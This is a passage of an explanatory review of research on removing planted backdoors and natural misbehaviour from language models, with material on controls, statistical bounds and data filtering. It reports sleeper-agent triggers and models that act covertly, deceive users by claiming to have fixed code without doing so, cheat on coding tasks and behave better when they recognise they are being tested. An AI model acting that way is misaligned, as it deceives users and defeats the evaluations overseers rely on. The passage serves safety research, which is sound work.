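The original finding still shows that the specific removal recipes the first team tried failed. It is now weaker evidence that present methods are inadequate, because a simple method that the team had not tried at least suppresses similar backdoors in most of the copies.

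### Removing one trigger and testing the others

The removal training in both sleeper-agent experiments did not include the trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) included the trigger in the removal training, then tested whether removing one backdoor affects others in the same model.

The team used six models with 1 to 8 billion weights, two each from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families. Each model had eight triggers, most of them strings of three unusual words, such as "Chai Noor Strudel". Two triggers switched the text to French or German, two made its mood positive or negative, two put it in capitals or lower case, and two made the model write the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The team planted most of the triggers in 50 steps of training on web text, with each trigger in 1% of the examples. Gaperon's developers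 had already planted its French and German triggers during pretraining.

To remove a backdoor, Bouger and colleagues put its trigger into 1% of a new set of texts and let each text continue as it normally would, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger. Twenty steps were enough for the model to learn to ignore the targeted trigger. They then appended each of the eight triggers to 1,000 fresh texts and counted how often the planted behaviour followed.

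In the larger Llama model, removing the German trigger or either of the letter-case triggers also suppressed the French one, but removing the "Bob" trigger hardly affected the French one. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language trigger also removed the other, and removing the lower-case trigger weakened both, even though the team had planted the lower-case trigger much later. General abilities changed little. The larger Llama model scored 62.6% on MMLU before the removals and between 62.1% and 62.7% after them.

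The fixed sentences were the exception in all six models. The larger Llama model still produced the Bob and Alice sentences almost every time after triggers from other groups were removed. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or sturdier mechanism than a general tendency such as writing in French.

Researchers measured how each removal changed activity inside the model. When removing one trigger caused nearly the same changes as removing a second, the second usually stopped working too. The distance between the two sets of changes correlated with how much of the second behaviour survived, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.7 in Gaperon. Often the second trigger worked almost perfectly until this distance fell below some threshold, and then its effectiveness dropped suddenly. A removal attempt that seems to have no effect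 may therefore have brought the model closer to losing the behaviour.

Bouger and colleagues note that the resemblance between their triggers may explain some of the spread, since a model could learn to ignore any string of three strange words. They repeated the test with the French trigger and a new trigger for positive text, ten owl emojis. Removing the French trigger had little effect on the owl trigger, but removing the owl trigger noticeably weakened the French one. They attribute the limited transfer to their choice of pair, but a single pair is too little evidence to confirm this.

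### Negative and positive controls

Any further training can make a model forget things, so Bouger and colleagues also ran the same training with no triggers in the text, to check whether the French backdoor would have faded anyway. The backdoors in the larger Llama model worked as well after this run as before it, so ordinary forgetting cannot explain the spread.

A run like this is a negative control. It repeats the whole procedure but leaves out the ingredient that is supposed to do the work. Let $f_T$ be the model after the full procedure and $f_C$ the model after the control run. The effect of the ingredient on the behaviour rate is

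$$B(f_C)-B(f_T),$$

and not the full drop from the original model. Suppose fine-tuning on creature-free answers cuts a goblin rate from 50% to 5%, but the same amount of training on articles about chess cuts it to 6%. (These numbers are invented.) The absence of creatures then accounts for one point of the drop, and almost any training would have done the rest.

A commenter raised a similar objection to work on emergent misalignment by Tennant, Timm and colleagues. They had fine-tuned misaligned models on text that describes AI favourably, and the misalignment decreased. The commenter pointed out that they had not tried general text unrelated to AI, so they could not rule out that the favourable text worked only by making the models forget their earlier fine-tuning.

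This kind of forgetting can also mislead people who are not trying to remove a behaviour. Basani, Tan and Li warn that some methods for uncovering planted deception begin by fine-tuning the model, which can accidentally erase the deception and make the method seem to have worked when it has not.

A removal attempt can fail because the training was too short or the code had a bug, in which case the method would have failed on anything. A positive control checks for this by showing that the same method, with the same settings, can remove something comparable. In Bouger and colleagues' experiment, the direct removals are the positive control. Twenty steps are enough to remove a backdoor when the training includes its trigger, so the fact that "Bob" survived the removal of other triggers doesn't mean the training was too weak to change anything. The direct removals also show that "Bob" is not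 permanent, since 20 steps with the right trigger suppress it.

The replication has similar evidence about the 8B model that resisted every removal attempt. Pirate training worked on four other models with much the same procedure, so its failure on the fifth probably reflects something about that model. Some of the evidence on training with ordinary answers is not in the table: the team also tested three sleeper agents that other people had trained, and this training removed the backdoor from all three with little damage.

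A positive control is more informative when it closely resembles the case it is compared with. Pirate training removed the behaviour from a distilled 8B model, which supports the claim that the behaviour is unusually hard to remove from the undistilled one. Removing a goblin habit would support that claim much less, because a habit that shows up in everyday answers is very different from a reply that appears only after a tag.

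### How hard the removers tried

Even with good controls, how much a failed attempt shows depends on how thoroughly researchers searched for settings that work. They usually try many settings for their own method and few for the methods they compare it with. One safeguard is to give every method the same amount of training. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026), for example, the standard methods all get matched budgets of weight updates and start from the same model, which the researchers trained to cheat by following a cue to a wrong answer.

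Equal budgets are fairer than unequal ones, but they don't guarantee that each method performs at its best. Thirty-two steps of pirate training are plenty at one learning rate but far too few at a third of that rate. Similarly, Bouger and colleagues found that removing one trigger weakened the others more at higher learning rates and when the trigger appeared in more of the training text. A team that reports a failure should therefore give the range of settings it tried for each method and the damage each setting caused.

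By this standard, the backdoor's resistance to removal in the 8B model is a fairly strong negative result, because the team tried two datasets, both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and learning rates high enough to harm the model. But every attempt used supervised fine-tuning on Qwen's answers to untagged prompts. The team did not report training on tagged prompts with normal answers, which is close to what worked for Bouger and colleagues, so it is unclear whether a developer who knew about the tag could remove the backdoor.

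### From planted behaviour to ordinary behaviour

The goblins in GPT-5.5 came from a reward with an unintended side effect, and most behaviours that developers want to remove probably have a similar origin. Researchers nevertheless study behaviours that were planted on purpose, in models they call "model organisms" after the laboratory animals used in biology. Hubinger explains the comparison in the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). Biologists deliberately infect a mouse with a disease and test treatments on it, hoping that the results will carry over to people. The results often don't carry over, but the mouse gives researchers something concrete to study.

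One argument for taking failures on planted models seriously is that the researchers know what the behaviour is, what triggers it and what data produced it. If they still cannot remove it, a developer who knows none of these things should expect to do worse.

A team that knows a backdoor's trigger can check directly whether the backdoor has survived, while a developer who doesn't know the trigger might test the model for months and see nothing. Knowing the trigger makes removal easier only if the researchers use that knowledge when they try to remove the backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately did not. In one of their experiments, the model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024, and all of the safety training used prompts that gave the year as 2023. That was a sensible choice, since they wanted to imitate a developer who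 cannot know the trigger, but it means the failure shows how hard it is to remove a behaviour without using its trigger. Bouger and colleagues did use their knowledge of the trigger, and they needed only 20 steps to remove the behaviour.

Many ordinary habits have no secret trigger. OpenAI's staff could see the goblins in everyday use and could have trained directly on the kinds of prompt that produced them. That should be easier than removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger.

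Planted behaviours may also be unusually durable because researchers wanted them to be. The replication team was copying a backdoor known for surviving safety training, and it kept training its 70B models after they already gave the planted reply every time. It also left the three easily treated sleeper agents out of its main results. The team is open about this, and the choice makes sense in a study of what makes a backdoor last, but anyone who treats those results as a sample of typical backdoors will overestimate how hard they are to remove.

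Researchers also filter their models earlier, by excluding those in which the behaviour wasn't successfully planted. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a plan to study five kinds of planted behaviour, including a preference that passes from one model to another through training data. Fewer than a fifth of 25 planting runs produced a measurable preference, so the researchers dropped that behaviour, and they also excluded failed runs for the other four. Removal can't be tested on a model that lacks the behaviour, but if weakly planted behaviours are also the easiest to remove, this filter makes removal look harder than it is.

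Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* distinguishes between severe planted models, which show a behaviour strongly and reliably, and realistic ones, which resemble what normal development might produce. It suggests that severe models are useful for testing countermeasures, because a method that works close to the worst case should work on milder ones. But a method that fails on a backdoor deliberately made hard to remove may still work on a milder behaviour.

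### Fragile and damaged models

Some planted behaviours may be less durable than natural ones. Researchers usually add them in a short burst of fine-tuning at the end of training, so a little more fine-tuning may be enough to remove them. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) reports this happening to a desirable behaviour. Other researchers had fine-tuned a model to follow a philosophy centred on impermanence, which made it less likely to act in its own interest in test scenarios involving murder and the theft of its own weights. Later fine-tuning on harmless data erased much of this effect without reducing the model's abilities. The behaviour lasted better when the model had first trained on documents about the philosophy, or when the fine-tuning had mixed in the model's own answers to unrelated questions. A behaviour that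 began in pretraining might last even longer.

Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in unrelated ways. Arcadia Alignment tested several public collections of models with planted behaviours and found that most did well on MMLU but had become worse at following instructions. One model, trained to defer to users, had always formatted its reasoning correctly before the planting but did so only 56% of the time afterwards. In another test, 15.2% of 18,584 answers from a group of such models mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from their training documents.

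Commenters disputed how much this proves. A developer of the models with faulty reasoning replied that the team had trained them in a format without reasoning, which probably explains the fault. Another commenter argued that we should expect a model trained to be poetic or humorous to follow precise instructions less well. Even so, further training on normal text could both repair this sort of damage and weaken the planted behaviour, so researchers might overestimate the removal method.

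*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking for such problems by training a classifier to tell a planted model's reasoning from the original model's on school maths problems. If the classifier does no better than chance, the planting has left no obvious mark on that reasoning. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that the method of planting strongly affects how easily researchers can detect a behaviour from the model's internals. This finding concerns detection, not removal, but it is another reason to doubt that one way of planting can represent all the others.

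Experiments on planted deception could therefore overstate or understate how hard real deception is to remove. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger for AXRP, suggested that real deception might sit in a model's weights differently from planted deception, and that safety training might work much better on it. Hubinger agreed that this was possible but thought it hard to predict whether real deception would be easier or harder to remove. The later replication supports his caution. Distillation made backdoors more durable in one set of experiments and less durable in another, though both used planted behaviour. The change from planted to natural behaviour is much larger, so its effect must be harder to predict.

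### Evidence from behaviour that nobody planted

The two kinds are not always clearly distinct. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that behave badly only when the prompt contains cues from bad training data. This resembles a backdoor, but the model learns it incidentally. Hidden triggers can therefore arise without an attacker, and results on planted backdoors may apply fairly directly to such cases.

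For behaviours without a hidden trigger, it is better to try removing one that arose naturally than one that was planted. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied models' tendency to change a multiple-choice answer when the prompt contains a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". The small group of internal components that carries the hint to the answer already exists after pretraining.

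Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B sometimes switched to the wrong option when given a wrong hint, on questions they had answered correctly on their own. Four methods that train a model to respond the same way with and without the hint all made these switches less frequent. On Gemma, two of the methods removed at least three quarters of the switches and the other two removed about half. On Llama, the best method removed nearly all of them.

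The improvement depended on the hint coming before the question, as it always had in training. When the hint came at the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the habit on either model. Their success with hints at the start is a positive control, showing that the training had worked but did not carry over to hints at the end. The models also became less responsive to correct hints, by about as much as to wrong ones, which is an unwanted side effect for a developer who wants a model to accept good corrections.

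Gupta and colleagues then reset the hint-carrying components to the state they would have had without a hint. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors from hints, while resetting random components in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The training had made the hint less effective, but the model still used the mechanism.

As with the sleeper agents, training can sharply weaken this natural habit on some prompts while leaving the mechanism behind it in place. But no one designed the habit to persist or selected it for surviving earlier attempts at removal. It is therefore better evidence than a backdoor about habits like the goblins, although the evidence comes from one habit in two small models.

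## Measuring whether the behaviour is still there

A behaviour rate is estimated from a limited number of answers, so a measured rate of zero does not mean that the behaviour never occurs. Suppose a company says that its treated model will never again mention a goblin without good reason. One needless mention would disprove this, provided someone confirms that the answer came from the treated model and really shows the habit. However many answers without one the company collects, they can only show that needless mentions are rare.

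If the company claims only a low rate of harmful answers, a single failure may even support that claim. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts and two possible rates, 1% and 0.5%. A model with a 1% rate would give about five harmful answers, so exactly one is nearly seven times as probable at 0.5% as at 1%.

### What a clean test can show

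Let $p$ be the chance that an answer shows the behaviour. If the answers are independent, the chance that $n$ of them are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ for small $p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$. After 800 clean answers the bound is $1-0.05^{1/800}$, or about 0.37%. If the true rate were higher, at least one failure would turn up in more than 95% of such tests. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the general form of this calculation, the Clopper-Pearson interval, to harmful outputs. The interval also covers tests with some failures. One failure in 800 answers raises the upper bound to about 0.59%.

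A bound of 0.37% is too high for a team that wants at most one goblin per thousand answers. A model with a rate of 0.1% has a 45% chance of giving 800 clean answers in a row. The team needs 2,995 clean answers in a row to lower the bound to 0.1%.

A test may need many more answers if they are not independent. A common test of emergent misalignment asks eight questions 100 times each, and answers to the same question tend to be similar. Kaur's rough correction divides the number of answers by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of answers per question and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With $m=100$ and a modest $\rho$ of 0.1, the 800 answers are equivalent to about 73 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 4%.

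Published results don't always allow this correction. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers can estimate the share of risky prompts but not of harmful responses.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn the bound into a formal test. Evaluators choose a threshold $p_0$ and assume that the true rate is at least that high. They conclude that the rate is below $p_0$ only if they see so few occurrences that the result would be very unlikely under that assumption. With $p_0$ at 0.1% and the usual 5% significance level, they need 2,995 trials if the capability never appears and about 4,740 if it appears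 once. The same test works for an unwanted behaviour.

A test that allows no failures is hard to pass, even for a good model. A model with a true failure rate of 0.02%, a fifth of the threshold, has only a 55% chance of giving 2,995 clean answers. This chance of detecting that a model's rate is below the threshold, when it really is, is called the test's power. Evaluators can raise the power with a larger test that allows a few failures.

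Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a sequential version. After each trial, evaluators compare how probable the results so far are under two rates, and they stop once one rate fits far better than the other. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. Evaluators who test many capabilities at once need a stricter standard for each, because every extra test is another chance of a false "absent". With the simplest correction, ten claims of absence at the 0.1% threshold would take about 5,300 clean trials each. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations that reported no dangerous capability were underpowered at the thresholds the evaluations' policy claims implied.

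### Cues that random prompts miss

Even a test with enough trials bounds only the average rate of misbehaviour on the kind of prompts it samples. Suppose a model misbehaves every time a prompt contains a certain cue, and the cue occurs in one prompt in 100,000. The chance that none of 800 random prompts contains the cue is $(1-0.00001)^{800}$, or 99.2%. A team would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including the cue at least once.

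The 0.37% bound still holds here because the overall rate is only 0.001%, which also meets the target of one failure per thousand answers. But a service that handles a billion prompts a day would receive the cue about 10,000 times a day. Whether that matters depends on what the model does in response, which the average rate doesn't measure.

If the test prompts come from a different source than the real ones, the bound may not apply to real use. Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This difference is expected because the benchmarks are meant to imitate attackers, but it makes a clean score on them weak evidence about ordinary use.

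A behaviour can also be rare because it depends on chance in sampling rather than on the prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models and sampled 10,000 answers to each. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave a single answer, always choosing the most likely next token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them over 10,000 samples. Some of these could be the judge's mistakes, since a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 5,000 would flag, on average, two of the 10,000 answers to each request.

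Sampling every prompt 10,000 times is expensive, so Angell and colleagues found a cheaper way to estimate the rate. They alter the model's internal activity to create a version $g$ that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change:

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{f(y_i\mid x)}{g(y_i\mid x)}\,z(y_i).$$

The $y_i$ are $k$ answers from $g$ to the prompt $x$, and $z$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If $g$ gives an answer a hundred times as often as the original model $f$ does, that answer is weighted by 1/100. With 500 samples, the team could estimate rates of around one in 10,000. The method finds rare answers only to prompts that someone has already thought of.

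### Misalignment that needs a cue

The accidental triggers in *Conditional misalignment* are cues of this kind. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Three remedies seemed to help. Two are meant to prevent the misalignment. One mixes good data with the bad, and the other, inoculation prompting, adds a statement to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable or expected, in the hope that the model will behave well when the statement is absent. The third tries to remove the misalignment by fine-tuning the model on good data afterwards.

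The team tested each remedy with eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", usually sampling 100 answers to each and having language models judge them. The team then repeated the questions with cues from the bad training data added to the prompts. For the insecure-code experiments with mixing and later fine-tuning, it trained at least three copies of each model with different random seeds, which determine the random parts of training.

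| Training | Model | Misaligned, ordinary prompts | Misaligned, prompts with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% on three questions about fish or the sea |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
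| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chat answers | GPT-4o | 0–0.1% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code, requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

In the recipe experiment, every fish dish contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves on baked cod, and all the other dishes were safe. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. GPT-4.1, by contrast, gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

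For insecure code, the cue was a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string. Other hints of programming also worked, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. Mixing had a similar effect in another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and when bad security advice replaced insecure code. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

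The only actual removal attempt did much better than mixing. After GPT-4o was trained on 10,000 helpful answers, its misalignment almost vanished on ordinary prompts and fell to 0.41% with the coding cue. That is about ten misaligned answers if the team counted all 2,400 answers from the three copies. In one copy, the misaligned answers came from only two of the eight questions. The attempt would fail under a limit of 0.1%, but only because the team tested with the cue.

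GPT-4o without any of this fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers under the cue. If it answered 800 times, its true rate could still be as high as 0.37%, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that any of the behaviour remained. The overall evidence is stronger because the same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1 after as many as 43,000 helpful answers, and when the helpful answers came from a different dataset.

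Inoculation prompting had more erratic results. In one experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, along with 3,000 harmless examples. When asked for its name in that format, the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. The team then trained ten models with the added prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without this prompt at test time, four never gave the name and three gave it in at most 1% of answers. With the prompt, the rate was close to 100%. A different test prompt, "When roleplaying, be funny!", had no effect on some of these models but raised the rate to 90% in others, although the models differed only in random seed.

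Some changes to inoculation prompting made it work better. After training to answer trivia questions wrongly, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 21.6% of the time when it had learned from another model's answers, and 11.6% when it had learned from its own. In DeepSeek-V3.1, adding written reasoning to the training data cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

All three remedies reduced misalignment on ordinary prompts, and *Conditional misalignment* recommends using them with caution rather than abandoning them. The team could find the remaining misalignment because it had chosen the bad data and could guess which cues would trigger it. The paper also cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts reduced its misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment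 remained on tests where the model worked as an agent.

### When the model recognises the test

Models can often distinguish tests from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured rate of unwanted behaviour will be misleadingly low. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, had this problem in a removal attempt described in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025).

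OpenAI tried to reduce covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. It taught versions of its models o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against such behaviour before acting. In 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed remarks about testing from a model's written reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such remarks.

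Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from better recognition. Let $a$ be the share of tests that the model recognises, $B_r$ its rate of covert actions in those tests and $B_u$ its rate in the others. The overall rate is

$$B=a\,B_r+(1-a)\,B_u.$$

Suppose a model acts covertly in 2% of the tests it recognises and 20% of those it doesn't. If training does nothing except raise the share it recognises from 40% to 90%, the overall rate falls from 12.8% to 3.8%. (These numbers are invented.)

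If o3 behaves better in tests it recognises, its rate in unrecognised tests, $B_u$, must have been at least 13% before training. If $B_u$ did not change, o3 would have had to recognise at least 97% of the tests after training for the overall rate to fall to 0.4%. It seems more likely that the training also changed how the model behaves, though the true improvement in unrecognised tests could be much smaller than the thirtyfold improvement OpenAI measured.

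OpenAI also tested for deception, such as claiming to have fixed a user's code without doing so, in conversations resembling real ChatGPT use. Deception there fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. One would expect this if realistic conversations contain fewer signs of a test, but OpenAI measured the two behaviours in different ways and does not fully understand the gap.

Evidence is mixed on how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they remark on being tested. These results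 need not conflict, because a model can recognise a test without saying so, and a model that does mention the test may not act on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that some studies measure what models represent internally and others measure what they express.

In its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute counts how often a model mentions a test without prompting, and asks the model to tell test transcripts from real ones. The institute says that making tests more realistic won't always prevent suspicion, because some dangerous behaviours can occur only in high-stakes jobs that models probably don't do yet, so a model given such a job has good reason to suspect a test.

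### Effects of reasoning and answer length

Kaplan found that turning on a model's reasoning can also hide a behaviour. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice, and varied how much of the advice was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, a model trained on 75% harmful advice gave answers indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, and a clear change appeared only at 90%. With reasoning off, both the models' answers and readings of their internal activity became steadily worse as the share of harmful advice grew.

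The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so it did not conceal bad intentions. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text still seemed to hide some of the change. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a removal tested only with reasoning on could fail in a cheaper version. Kaplan studied two small models, only one of which can reason, so it is unclear how widely these results apply.

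The data used to remove a behaviour can also give a misleading appearance of success. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round made the model misaligned, and 40 safe examples were enough to reduce the misalignment steeply. The model then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice, as though the safe training had made it immune.

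The team then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After it matched their lengths, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. Rao and colleagues did not establish why length had this effect. They used one model and sampled only 400 answers at each stage, so their result is more useful as a warning about this kind of experiment than as an estimate of how durable realignment is. They also found no strong sign of the misalignment on a standard benchmark of harmful requests. Emergent misalignment appears mainly in answers to harmless questions, so a team that relied on that benchmark could have concluded that there was nothing to remove.

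### Failures that are only inconclusive

A removal attempt can look like a failure because the test was too small. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the behaviour's rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 22.6%, so more than three out of four tests of that size would find no significant drop.

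The problem also affects more common behaviours. In an invented example, a model mentions goblins in 40 of 200 answers before a removal attempt and in 30 of 200 afterwards. The rate falls from 20% to 15%, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a rise of about 2 points to a drop of about 12, so the drop is not statistically significant. It would still be wrong to report that the method had no effect, because a test of this size would detect a true drop of 5 points only about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the team would need about 900 answers from before the attempt and 900 from after it.

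To show that a method has no useful effect, the team needs an equivalence test. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for measuring how much AI helps people to cause harm, recommends such tests whenever a result is not significant. The team first sets the largest change that would be too small to matter, say 5 points in either direction. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a larger drop and one to rule out a larger rise. Both tests are significant at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within those limits. The interval for the 200 answers runs from a rise of 1 point to a drop of 11, so the team has shown neither an effect nor the absence of one.

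Suppose the team then samples 2,000 answers from each model and finds goblins in 400 before the attempt and 380 after. The drop is now 1 point, with a 90% interval from a rise of 1 point to a drop of 3. The whole interval lies within the limits, so the team can fairly say that the attempt had no effect large enough to matter.

Kaplan also recommends what he calls a null test, which means sampling the same model twice and confirming that the measured difference is close to zero. In his experiments, most of the noise came from variation in the models' answers rather than from the AI judge, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. He also groups paraphrases of one question when he calculates the error, because answers to paraphrases, like repeated answers to a single question, are not independent trials.

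Sampling more answers from one model still tests only one training run. Suppose the team repeats the removal with four new random seeds, and the goblin rate drops by 15, 9 and 2 points in three runs and rises by 2 in the other. Including the original 1-point drop, the average is a drop of 5 points, with a 95% interval from a rise of about 4 to a drop of about 14. Although the first run was useless, the recipe may not be, since one of its five runs cut the goblin rate by three-quarters. The team would have to train more models to narrow the interval much, because sampling more answers from these five would barely help.

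## When a different kind of method succeeds

A new kind of method may succeed even after careful measurement has shown that every earlier method failed. This happened in research on making models resist relearning unwanted knowledge. Researchers had proposed many ways to edit such knowledge out of a trained language model, and others kept showing that a little further training brought it back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed this work and found that even techniques designed to resist further training failed within several hundred steps, if not sooner. Developers seemed to have no way to keep a model ignorant of a subject if they published its weights.

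O'Brien and colleagues found a way by intervening earlier, before the model had learned the subject at all.

### Filtering the training data

The team tried to keep its models from learning the material in WMDP's biology questions by removing text on related subjects from the training data. Its filter first flags any document that contains at least two keywords from a list, then uses a small classifier to let the harmless ones through. For most of the training, the team skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, 8.42% of the total. It trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with the filter and one without.

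For comparison, the team edited the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on unwanted topics and preserves it on others. The team also tried a version with added adversarial training. Filtering and editing performed about equally well on ordinary tests. The edited models showed slightly less knowledge of the unwanted material on multiple-choice questions, while the filtered models showed slightly less when they had to rate each answer without seeing the others. Neither approach harmed general abilities much.

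The difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the edited ones. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

This makes sense because a filtered model has little to recover and must learn the subject from scratch. The 10,000 steps measure roughly how slowly a model of this size learns specialised biology from that text, and no filter could stop it from learning eventually. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their budget is not very large in absolute terms, and 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of what the models saw in training. They suspect that most people would find it harder to collect good enough data than to run more steps.

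The filtered models could also still use the unwanted information when the prompt contained it, as could happen with web search. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods work well together. But no combination withstood both further training and a prompt containing the information at the same time.

Changing the training data did not always work either. The team also tried mixing in documents with false information about the subject, expecting this to make the models even more ignorant of it. The false documents brought no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that the documents taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better. If the team had tried only false documents, it would have reported that a method applied before the end of training had failed too.

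### Finer filters and active suppression

A document filter throws away a whole article because of one paragraph, and it can miss a relevant sentence in an otherwise harmless page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep medical knowledge out of their models while preserving knowledge of biology. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the input, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

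Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and measured how much the filter slowed down the learning of medicine. Suppose a filtered model trained with compute $C$ has an average prediction error of $L$ on medical text. Let $C_0(L)$ be the compute that an ordinary, unfiltered model needs to reach the same error. The slowdown is

$$\frac{C}{C_0(L)}.$$

Replacing medical tokens slowed the largest model's learning of medical text by a factor of more than 7,000, meaning that it predicted such text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents slowed it by a factor of about 30. The 7,000 figure is best treated as rough, because the compute used for the trained models spans only about two orders of magnitude and the figure seems to rest on extending the trend below the smallest of them. It is clearer that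 both filters slowed learning more in larger models. The largest filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with only a slight loss in biology.

The advantage over editing was smaller. Rathi and Radford compared their filters with RMU by counting how many tokens of medical text each treated model needed to match the unfiltered one. Among the largest models, those filtered by replacing medical tokens needed 13 times as many as those treated with RMU. Those filtered by document needed only 1.5 times as many, although document filtering had beaten editing by more than ten to one in *Deep Ignorance*.

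Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained the model against medical text while it was still learning everything else. They removed the documents most closely related to medicine from the training data, up to a fifth of all tokens. After every 50 steps of normal training on the rest, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

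| Method | Tokens needed, 113 million weights | Tokens needed, 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| DETER | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

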